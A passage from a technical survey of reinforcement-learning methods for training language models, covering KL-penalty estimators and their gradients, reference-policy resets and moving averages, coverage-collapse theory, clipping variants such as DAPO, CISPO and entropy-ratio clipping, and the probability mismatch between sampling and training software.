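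The table gives pass@16, the chance in percent that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no penalty | 86.15 | 29.43 | 34.16 | 64.28 |
| 4B, ordinary penalty | 91.11 | 46.53 | 50.89 | 72.50 |
| 4B, FRPO | 92.93 | 41.09 | 42.17 | 72.23 |
| 30B, no penalty | 91.63 | 53.06 | 27.45 | 66.33 |
| 30B, ordinary penalty | 90.23 | 51.25 | 22.04 | 62.86 |
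| 30B, FRPO | 96.07 | 63.88 | 45.23 | 77.71 |

FRPO did much better than the ordinary penalty at 30B, where it also kept the policy's entropy higher. At 4B the ordinary penalty did better on both AIME tests, and its average accuracy over single attempts was higher on all six tests that Yao and colleagues used. At 1.7B the results were mixed. The derivation is sound for on-policy training, but the extra term is a sum over the rest of the response, so it gets larger and noisier as responses get longer. At the example's rate of departure, an 8,192-token response, the longest the experiments allowed, would lower the first token's advantage by 2.3, enough to turn an advantage of 1.73 negative.

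FRPO also differs from RLMEC in which tokens it penalizes. Its correction measures how far the policy being trained departs from the reference policy, without regard to whether a token is a mistake. If the reference policy was just as likely as the trained policy to write "3×4=14", the wrong number gets no extra penalty.

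## From 2024: the penalty dropped, corrected and given a moving reference

The omission that FRPO repairs goes back to GRPO's original design. Earlier methods, such as the one behind InstructGPT, subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss, which kept the calculation of the advantage simple. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big) - \beta\,\hat{D}_t\Big]$$

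where $\hat{D}_t$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy at token $t$. Both terms have the factor $1/|y|$, so β in effect weighs a response's total divergence against its advantage. Suppose the policy has moved by 0.028 nats per token. With β = 0.04, the penalty comes to 1.12 for a 1,000-token response and 11.2 for a 10,000-token one. In the earlier group of eight, the advantages of right and wrong answers differed by only 2.3. The same coefficient therefore restrains long reasoning much more than short answers.

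### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Reasoning training teaches a model to write long solutions that its starting model seldom writes. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that a penalty for distance from the starting model is unnecessary because the trained model can end up far from it. The reward came from a checker, so the penalty was also less necessary as a guard against reward hacking. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a reference policy.

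DAPO's results do not show whether dropping the penalty helped. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50% as the researchers added five changes to ordinary GRPO one at a time, but dropping the penalty was not one of them.

Other evidence suggests that whether the penalty helps depends on the task and the starting model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, notes that the case for removing the penalty often comes from experiments on base models without fine-tuning. NVIDIA started from a model that could already write coherent reasoning, and found that a small penalty made training more stable and kept entropy from falling too far.

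### Three estimates of one divergence

The exact KL divergence at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Storing that many probabilities for every position takes a lot of memory, so most software estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone. Let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$, with both probabilities computed in the same context. A 2020 note by John Schulman gives three estimators:

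$$k_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

For the earlier toy distribution, with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the reference policy and (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) as the current one, the true divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.028 nats.

| Sampled token | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.86 | 0.154 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| but | 1.20 | −0.182 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| if | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
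| Average under the current policy | | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.028 |

The k1 estimator is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though a KL divergence cannot. The k3 estimator adds ρ − 1 to k1, which averages to zero because the reference probabilities sum to 1. This keeps the average correct, prevents negative estimates and, in the example, cuts the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.06. The k2 estimator is slightly off on average. The k3 estimator looks best by these values, and GRPO uses it.

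Training depends on the gradient, however. A change to the weights affects the average estimate in two ways: it changes the estimate for each token, and it changes how often the policy samples each token. When the estimate is part of the loss, the software differentiates only the estimate and treats the sampled tokens as given. The gradients are then

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla \ln\pi(y_t), \qquad \nabla k_2 = -\ln\rho\;\nabla \ln\pi(y_t), \qquad \nabla k_3 = (1-\rho)\,\nabla \ln\pi(y_t)$$

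and their averages over tokens from the current policy are

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_2] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_3] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The gradient of k1 averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so using k1 as a penalty in the loss only adds noise. The penalty is supposed to measure the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). The k2 estimator gives the wrong value for this divergence but has the correct gradient. The value of k3 is correct, but its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos drew attention to this problem in 2025.

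For small changes the two directions nearly agree, but they differ greatly for a token that the policy now almost never samples. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10% and the current policy 0.01%, so that ρ = 1,000. If the sampler draws this token, k3 multiplies its gradient by −999 and k2 by −6.9. On average over many samples, k3 pushes the token's logit up by about 0.1 and k2 by only 0.0007. The k3 estimator therefore pushes such tokens back up much more strongly, but through rare and very large corrections.

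Software can instead subtract the estimate from the reward. It then treats the estimate as a fixed number, so the gradient reflects only the change in sampling. This gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for k1, but for k3 the result can point in the wrong direction, as the gradients with respect to the three logits show.

| Token | Correct gradient (k2 in loss, k1 in reward) | k3 in loss | k3 in reward |
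|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.089 | 0.100 | −0.011 |
| but | −0.052 | −0.050 | −0.002 |
| if | −0.036 | −0.050 | 0.014 |

Training lowers a logit when the penalty's gradient is positive. The correct penalty lowers the logit for "so" and raises the other two, which moves the policy back toward the reference. With k3 in the reward, the penalty lowers the logit for "if", even though the policy has already halved that token's probability. This happens because k3 is positive whether a token's probability has risen or fallen, so using it as a negative reward also penalizes tokens that have become less likely.

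### Testing the estimators

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, on-policy, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | reverse KL over the whole response | stable |
| k1 in loss | zero | unstable at some settings |
| k3 in reward | neither direction | partial or complete collapse at every β |
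| k3 in loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

The runs with k1 in the loss support the theory well. When they were stable, they performed about as well as runs without a penalty. Llama was unstable at three of the four coefficients, perhaps because of the extra noise.

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 showed an average relative gain of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Smaller coefficients gave better results in both configurations.

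Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to an unbiased gradient, but that is only one possible explanation. The two configurations also penalize different divergences, and only k1 in the reward penalizes a token for departures from the reference policy that come later in the response. The same β may also restrain the policy more in one configuration than in the other.

The success of k1 in the reward seems to contradict the results of Yao and colleagues, whose runs collapsed when they put the penalty there. The results probably differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which distorts a penalty in the reward, whereas Shah and colleagues only compared each response with the average of the others.

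They left out k2, but *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested it in a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence became strongly negative and the gradient grew uncontrollably, while both stayed smooth throughout training with k2.

Penalties also helped when the training data came from an older policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown asynchronously, updating the policy while another copy generated responses. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting, but with β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable. Training without a penalty was unstable. Removing the penalty is therefore riskier with such data.

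### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance ratio $r_t$, which makes up for the tokens having come from an older policy. It also corrects the gradient, because differentiating the product brings back the missing effect on sampling:

$$\nabla(r_t k_3) = r_t\big[(\rho - 1 - \ln\rho) + (1-\rho)\big]\nabla\ln\pi(y_t) = -r_t \ln\rho\;\nabla\ln\pi(y_t)$$

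The terms in ρ cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient. For the abandoned token above, the factor shrinks from −999 to −6.9 if the policy has not changed since sampling. If the token's probability was 1% at sampling and is now 0.01%, the factor is only −0.07. DeepSeek's researchers were particularly concerned about such tokens, arguing that k3's unbounded factors cause noisy updates, which make responses worse in later batches and eventually destabilize training.

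The correction is mathematically sound, but it applies only to the choice of token within a given context. The contexts still come from the rollout policy, and the penalty on each token still reflects only that token's departure from the reference model. DeepSeek also used the correction alongside several other stabilizing measures, so its contribution can't be isolated from the model's results. Keeping a penalty made sense for this model because one training stage combined checkable reasoning tasks with general tasks scored by a reward model, where over-optimization is a greater danger.

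### Resetting the reference

Even with a correct gradient, the penalty can keep the policy from improving further. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ordinary training with a checker stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in May 2025, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Right after each replacement, ρ is 1 for every token, so the penalty and its gradient are zero.

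*Scaling Up RL* describes such training in detail. NVIDIA trained a 1.5B model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with k3 in the loss and a β of only 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, the engineers reset the reference and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. The model's average single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

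Toward the end of the first in a series of training runs, validation scores fell despite the penalty. The engineers then reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved. This is the clearest evidence in the report that resets help, but there was no parallel run without a reset, and restarting the optimizer could have caused the recovery. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of responses per prompt.

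The k3 estimator may explain how a penalty with β = 0.0001 could hold anything back. A sampled token with ρ = 10,000 gets a factor of about β × 10,000 = 1, as large as a typical advantage. Such tokens are very rare, but each of NVIDIA's batches contained 4,096 responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, so a few could appear. If these tokens caused the penalty's effect, DeepSeek's correction would have removed some of the need for resets. No one appears to have tested this.

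### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of resetting the reference at intervals, Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move it a little after every update. They make its weights an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m$ = 0.99, the reference reflects roughly the last 100 updates. Earlier methods for preference training also used moving averages, but applied the penalty to whole responses instead of single tokens.

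Zhang and Ba analyzed the gap between the policy and its reference, assuming that the gradient changes slowly. Consider one direction in weight space with gradient $g$, and let λ be the sensitivity of the policy's output to that direction (an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix). Their equations imply that the gap settles at a constant size, after which each update moves the policy by

$$\eta g \cdot \frac{1-m}{1-m+\eta\beta\lambda}$$

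where η is the learning rate. With a fixed reference, $m$ = 1 and the movement is zero, because the penalty eventually balances the reward. With $m$ = 0.99, the policy keeps moving at half its unpenalized speed where ηβλ = 0.01, and at a tenth of it where ηβλ = 0.09. Where the output is insensitive to the weights, the penalty barely slows it. A moving average thus turns a limit on distance into a limit on speed, which is strictest for the changes that affect the output most. The system is stable if ηβλ is below $1 + m$ for the largest λ. Between $m$ and that limit, the gap oscillates as it settles.

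Zhang and Ba also improved the estimate of the divergence by computing it exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one sample. This gives the correct value and gradient on average without storing the whole vocabulary. Together, the two changes raised the accuracy of a 1.5B model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. For a 3B model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 27.4% to 40.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the moving reference from that of the better estimate.

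Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about where the penalty belongs. They found that penalizing each token for all later departures from the reference policy does not help in reasoning and search tasks, and they recommend a separate penalty for each token in the loss. Response length may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues limited on-policy responses to 1,024 tokens, while a long reasoning trace adds many more noisy terms to the sum of later penalties.

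### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for moving the reference. They ask whether training takes advantage of what the base model can already do, which they measure by response coverage:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{highest-scoring responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of attempts the policy π needs to produce a highest-scoring response, so lower is better. If a base model needs six attempts on average for a prompt, best-of-n sampling with 13 responses will find a highest-scoring one more than 90% of the time. Ideally, training from such a model would be similarly easy.

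The main negative theorem proves that it can be extremely slow. For any target accuracy ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with coverage of at most 6, for which the following holds. Plain policy gradient passes through a policy $\pi_t$ whose coverage is exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The number of steps $T$ that it needs to come within ε of the highest reward, and stay there, satisfies

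$$T = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}}{\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = \exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)\right)$$

where Ω means "at least in proportion to" and Θ means "in proportion to". This holds for every learning rate up to 1/5 and every coefficient of a KL penalty toward the base model, including zero. Meanwhile, the expected reward rises at every step, so a developer watching only the reward would see progress followed by a long plateau.

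Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor spillover between responses can cause the collapse.

Suppose, for example, that the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a second response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6. A thousand responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 0.2. The expected reward is 0.74. An update changes each response's logit by η times its probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 0.26 × η = 0.052η for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 × η = 0.096η for the second. The second response's logit rises more, despite its smaller advantage, because its probability is higher. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the second response's probability and the expected reward have risen, but the best response's probability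 has fallen.

In this example, the probability of the best response falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 before it recovers. In the theorem's problem, the fall is exponentially deep. Recovery is then slow because the update to the response's logit is proportional to the response's probability. At a probability of one in a million, even a large advantage hardly changes the logit.

A penalty that pulls the policy toward the base model acts too late. It adds β to a response's effective reward each time the response's probability falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). With β = 0.01, the probability would have to fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to make up a difference of 0.1 in reward. A stronger penalty would act sooner but would keep the final policy too far from the best one.

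The theorem applies less directly to reasoning tasks graded by a checker. If every reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward on one prompt equals the probability of a best response, so one cannot fall while the other rises. Coverage could still fall on some prompts as it rises on others, but the theorem does not address that case. It also assumes a reverse-KL penalty, whereas GRPO's k3 term follows the forward KL divergence, whose average pull on an abandoned response does not vanish. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse in practice because their example is so simple, but they have not demonstrated it in a language model.

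### What resets achieve in theory

Resets allow a strong penalty without stopping progress. Huang and colleagues analyze training in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the reference becomes the latest policy $\pi_t$, and the best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If every round reached this target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

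Each round multiplies the best responses by the largest factor, so their probability never falls. After t rounds, the reward is at most β ln(C_base)/t below the highest possible reward, where C_base is the base model's coverage.

Real training reaches each target only approximately, and errors can accumulate. The main positive theorem allows for this. If the KL divergence between the new policy and its target is at most $1/(64\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}\,T^2 \ln(eT))$ in each of $T$ rounds, the final policy is within $\beta \ln(2\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/T$ of the highest reward. For most prompts, every policy along the way also keeps at least half of the base model's probability of producing a best response.

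With ten rounds and a base coverage of 6, the tolerance is about 0.000008 nats, and "most prompts" means at least 72% of them. Huang and colleagues point out that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which may not be enough to get close to the target.

They then prove how much work certain algorithms need to meet this condition. The first, PPO-NoClip, uses importance ratios, resets and a KL penalty but no clipping. For policies with one trainable layer on top of fixed features, and rewards linear in those features, the number of gradient steps and samples it needs grows in proportion to C_base/ε³, apart from other factors such as the number of features. This growth is polynomial, whereas with a fixed reference it is exponential. But if one ignores constants, 1/ε³ is smaller than $e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ only once ε is below about 0.0035. In a simulation with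 exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and the plateau disappeared.

PPO-Lite adds clipping, and its result covers more general policies. Clipping stops a few huge importance ratios from dominating a batch, which limits the number of samples needed. The proof assumes that each round finds a nearly optimal policy, but doesn't show how many gradient steps that would take. With rewards up to $R$ in size, the clipping interval runs from $e^{-2R/\beta}$ to $e^{2R/\beta}$, so a stronger penalty requires a narrower interval. The interval applies to the ratio of a whole response, and at $\beta = R$ it is 0.14 to 7.4. PPO introduced clipping as a replacement for the penalty, but this analysis uses both.

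Similar guarantees hold for methods that fit the log ratio between the new policy and the latest one to the reward, as Moonshot did for its Kimi models. Comparing the new policy with the latest one has the effect of a reset, even though these methods have no explicit penalty.

These results do not prove that GRPO, as used in practice, avoids coverage collapse. The analyzed versions use raw rewards instead of advantages normalized within a group, and they treat each response as a single unit. The guarantees that cover gradient steps also assume fixed features. The results are more convincing as an explanation of why resets could help than as a prediction of how much a real training run would gain.

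### What resets give up

The formula for exact rounds also implies that $T$ rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as one round with coefficient β/$T$. Each reset therefore weakens the limit on the total distance from the base model, even though each round looks tightly controlled.

This matters when the reward has flaws. In the earlier example with an overrated response, one round at β = 0.5 raised the average true reward to 0.76. Five such rounds are equivalent to one at β = 0.1, which lowers it to 0.12, less than before training. The coverage guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the chance of writing the "best" response as judged by the measured reward, which here is the overrated one.

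*DeepSeekMath* had already combined resets with a partial remedy in 2024. With each new reference, its iterative version of GRPO also trains the reward model further on the current policy's responses, mixed with 10% of the older data, so that the reward model can learn to judge the kind of text the policy now writes. NVIDIA relied mostly on checkers, which reduces the risk of exploitation but not of forgetting. Its engineers sometimes reset the reference after validation scores had dropped, and a reference copied then can include the damage. Once they have replaced the original reference, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, so abilities that the reward does not measure lose the protection that a fixed reference gave them.

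## 2025: wider clipping and the gap between sampler and trainer

In runs without a KL penalty, clipping is often the only explicit limit on policy updates. During 2025, developers found two problems with it. The usual clipping interval restricts how much an update can raise the probability of rare tokens that a reasoning model may need. The importance ratio can also have the wrong denominator, because sampling and training software compute different probabilities from the same weights.

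### Entropy collapse and a higher upper bound

In long reasoning runs, the policy's entropy often drops quickly early in training, which *Scaling Up RL* calls entropy collapse. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, the responses to some prompts became nearly identical, which leaves GRPO few differences to compare.

ByteDance's researchers blamed the upper clipping bound. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its learning signal once its probability passes 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper bound never clips it. Likely tokens can therefore become almost certain while unlikely ones rise slowly. In the DAPO runs, the tokens clipped at the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

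DAPO raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 after one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds. If clipping held exactly, the token could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens toward zero.

Entropy stayed higher with the wider bound, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 36% to 38%, less than one problem out of 30. The largest gain among DAPO's changes, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. The ablation is therefore better evidence that the wider bound preserves entropy than that it improves accuracy. NVIDIA also found the wider bound effective against entropy collapse, along with two other remedies. One was an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold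 entropy at a target level, but it needs careful tuning.

### CISPO: capping the weight

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran into a similar problem while training a reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO's clipping removed forking tokens such as "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which were rare in the base model. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and the first could push such a token's ratio past the bound, after which the token contributed nothing to the other 15. Raising the bound, as DAPO does, worked less well in this setting.

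MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token. Its gradient for one token is

$$\min(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

CISPO treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability. PPO's gradient has the same form, but its weight is the full ratio, or zero when clipping applies. The table compares these weights, with an illustrative cap of 1.28 for CISPO.

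| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO, ε = 0.2 | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| negative | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.28 |

CISPO limits the strength of each update but never stops updating a token, so a token whose ratio has reached 3 still rises if its advantage is positive. CISPO is stricter than PPO only in the last row, where PPO does not cap the weight of a token with a negative advantage whose probability has gone up.

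In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO beat GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 after the same number of steps and matched DAPO in half the steps. The test covered only one model and one benchmark, but *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. MiniMax still used CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), although the method collapsed in some other experiments that year.

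### Limiting the change in entropy

CISPO and DAPO still base clipping only on the sampled token. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a change that this misses. Four tokens have old probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0, and new ones of 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the sampler drew the first token, its ratio is 0.96, so clipping has no effect even though entropy has risen from 0.422 to 0.666 nats.

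Entropy Ratio Clipping (ERC) divides the new policy's entropy at each position by the old policy's and drops the token's gradient if the ratio is outside 0.95 to 1.05. In the example the ratio is 1.58, so ERC drops the gradient. ERC applies this test in addition to ordinary clipping and ignores the sign of the advantage, so it also drops updates that would move the entropy back toward its old value.

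Adding ERC to DAPO raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 53.4% to 55.1% for a 1.5B model and from 65.3% to 66.2% for a 7B model. ERC also did better on AIME than a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Su and colleagues trained only on mathematics and leave open whether ERC helps in other domains.

ERC dropped about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for PPO's clipping. Most were in low-entropy positions, such as the "frac" and "sqrt" of mathematical notation. This happens because ERC uses a ratio of entropies, which can change a lot at these positions when little probability moves. If a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.9985 and a single alternative gains the difference, entropy rises by 42%, although only 0.05% of the probability has moved. ERC may therefore help partly for the same reason as training only on forking tokens, which also discards low-entropy positions.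 ERC can also miss large changes. Swapping the probabilities of two tokens at 0.6 and 0.1 moves half of all the probability but leaves the entropy unchanged.

### Same weights, different probabilities

All these tests compare the current policy with the policy that generated the response. Developers generate responses with fast sampling software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights and should compute the same probabilities.

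In June 2025, MiniMax noticed that its sampler and trainer assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. The reward did not grow until its engineers computed the output layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99. In August, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described this mismatch as a general problem of modern training systems. For some tokens, the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave a probability of 0.

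Rounding is the basic cause of the gap between sampler and trainer. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 and 1 first gives 258. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and that order depends on the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the chip. Sampling and training software use different kernels, and either may switch kernels when the batch size changes. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reported that the largest gaps grow with response length and with differences in how the sampling and training software split the model across chips.

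Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse. In each layer, a router scores many small networks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the output may change substantially. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of routers chose different experts in the two programs, and that for 94% of tokens the choice differed in at least one layer.

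Top-p sampling can add a further mismatch because it removes the least likely tokens before drawing one. In the earlier toy distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing "if", the 0.1 token, means the sampler draws from probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, while the trainer still computes 0.6 and 0.3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this by recording which tokens the sampler removed and removing them in training too.

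Stale weights are a separate source of off-policy data. Many systems keep generating responses while training continues, so a response that starts at step 100 may end at step 103. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that the two problems interact in mixture-of-experts models, because both rounding errors and new weights can change the routing.

### Why clipping does not notice

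The mismatch between sampler and trainer makes training off-policy even with only one update per batch. The responses come from the sampler's distribution μ, but the trainer computes the gradient using its own distribution π, so averaging over the responses no longer gives the gradient of the expected reward under either distribution.

PPO's importance ratio does not reveal this, because most software recomputes the old probabilities in the trainer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects:

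$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.30, the trainer recomputed it as 0.24, and an update raised it to 0.27. The update ratio, 0.27/0.24, is 1.125, so the token seems to have become more likely. But the new probability is only 0.9 times the sampler's. Clipping tests only the update ratio, so it does not detect the mismatch between sampler and trainer.

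### Measuring the mismatch and its effect

Researchers measure the mismatch by running sampled responses through the training software and comparing the two probabilities of each token. Ma and colleagues did this for about 20 million tokens. The estimated KL divergence was 0.0015 nats per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which has no experts to choose between. These averages are small, but the gap grew during training. In one GRPO run that collapsed, the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 for over 10% of tokens after 60 steps.

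If the mismatch between sampler and trainer grows before a collapse, it could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested this with VeXact, sampling software whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch and no clipping, once with vLLM as the sampler and once with VeXact. The vLLM run got worse after step 280, with its training reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

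Only the sampler differed, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause collapse. But the experiments covered mainly mathematics, and Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the mismatch could be negligible on simple tasks.

Using the sampler's own probabilities as PPO's denominator did not stop the reward from falling. In GRPO runs on a 1.7B model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities it eventually fell to nearly zero, and with the sampler's probabilities it fell to about 0.4. The proposed explanation is that training improves the trainer's version of the policy, but the improvement does not fully carry over to the sampler's. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage. With VeXact none did, which is surprising because shared weights alone can move token probabilities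 the wrong way.

### Corrections that leave the mismatch in place

Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's clipped PPO term by its mismatch ratio, up to a cap $C$:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)},\ C\right) \cdot \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

In the example above, the token gets a weight of 0.8. A token with probability 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer gets a weight of 0. With $C$ = 2, a token with probability 0.01 in the sampler and 0.5 in the trainer gets a weight of 2 instead of 50, so it cannot dominate the batch.

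The correction improved a 32B run and made no difference to a 1.5B run in which the mismatch was small. Sampling with 8-bit numbers is faster than with 16-bit numbers but increases the mismatch. With the correction, 8-bit sampling matched the performance of 16-bit sampling in the 32B setting, where sampling had taken about 70% of the training time.

Like DeepSeek's correction to the KL penalty, however, this correction accounts only for the choice of token in a given context. Accounting for differences in the contexts as well requires the mismatch ratio of the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios. This product varies enormously because small differences multiply. If every ratio in a 5,000-token response were 1.0005, the product would be about 12.

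Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem when four training runs of a tool-using 14B model collapsed, including runs with one update per batch. They proposed weighting each response by its full mismatch ratio and discarding it if the ratio exceeds a limit. In the later VeXact experiments, training that capped token weights and rejected whole responses closely followed the run without a mismatch. However, suitable thresholds are difficult to find without such a run for comparison, and rejected responses may contain useful information.

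DeepSeek's sequence masking discards only some responses. It removes response $i$ from the policy term of the loss if

$$\hat{A}_i < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \frac{\mu(y_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})} > \delta$$

where δ is a threshold. The numerator is the probability that the sampling software reported, so the test covers the mismatch and later updates together. If the probabilities in a response have fallen by 5% per token on average, the left side of the second condition is about 0.05.

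DeepSeek's researchers mask only responses with negative advantages. They argue that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a bad response that it would now rarely write can mislead training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that masking improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs, but gives no figures. Averaging over a response's tokens can also hide large changes, because increases in some tokens' probabilities cancel out decreases in others.

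None of these corrections can close the gap between training and deployment by reweighting or discarding responses. Training optimizes the policy as the training software computes it, but users receive responses from the sampling software.

### Finer numbers

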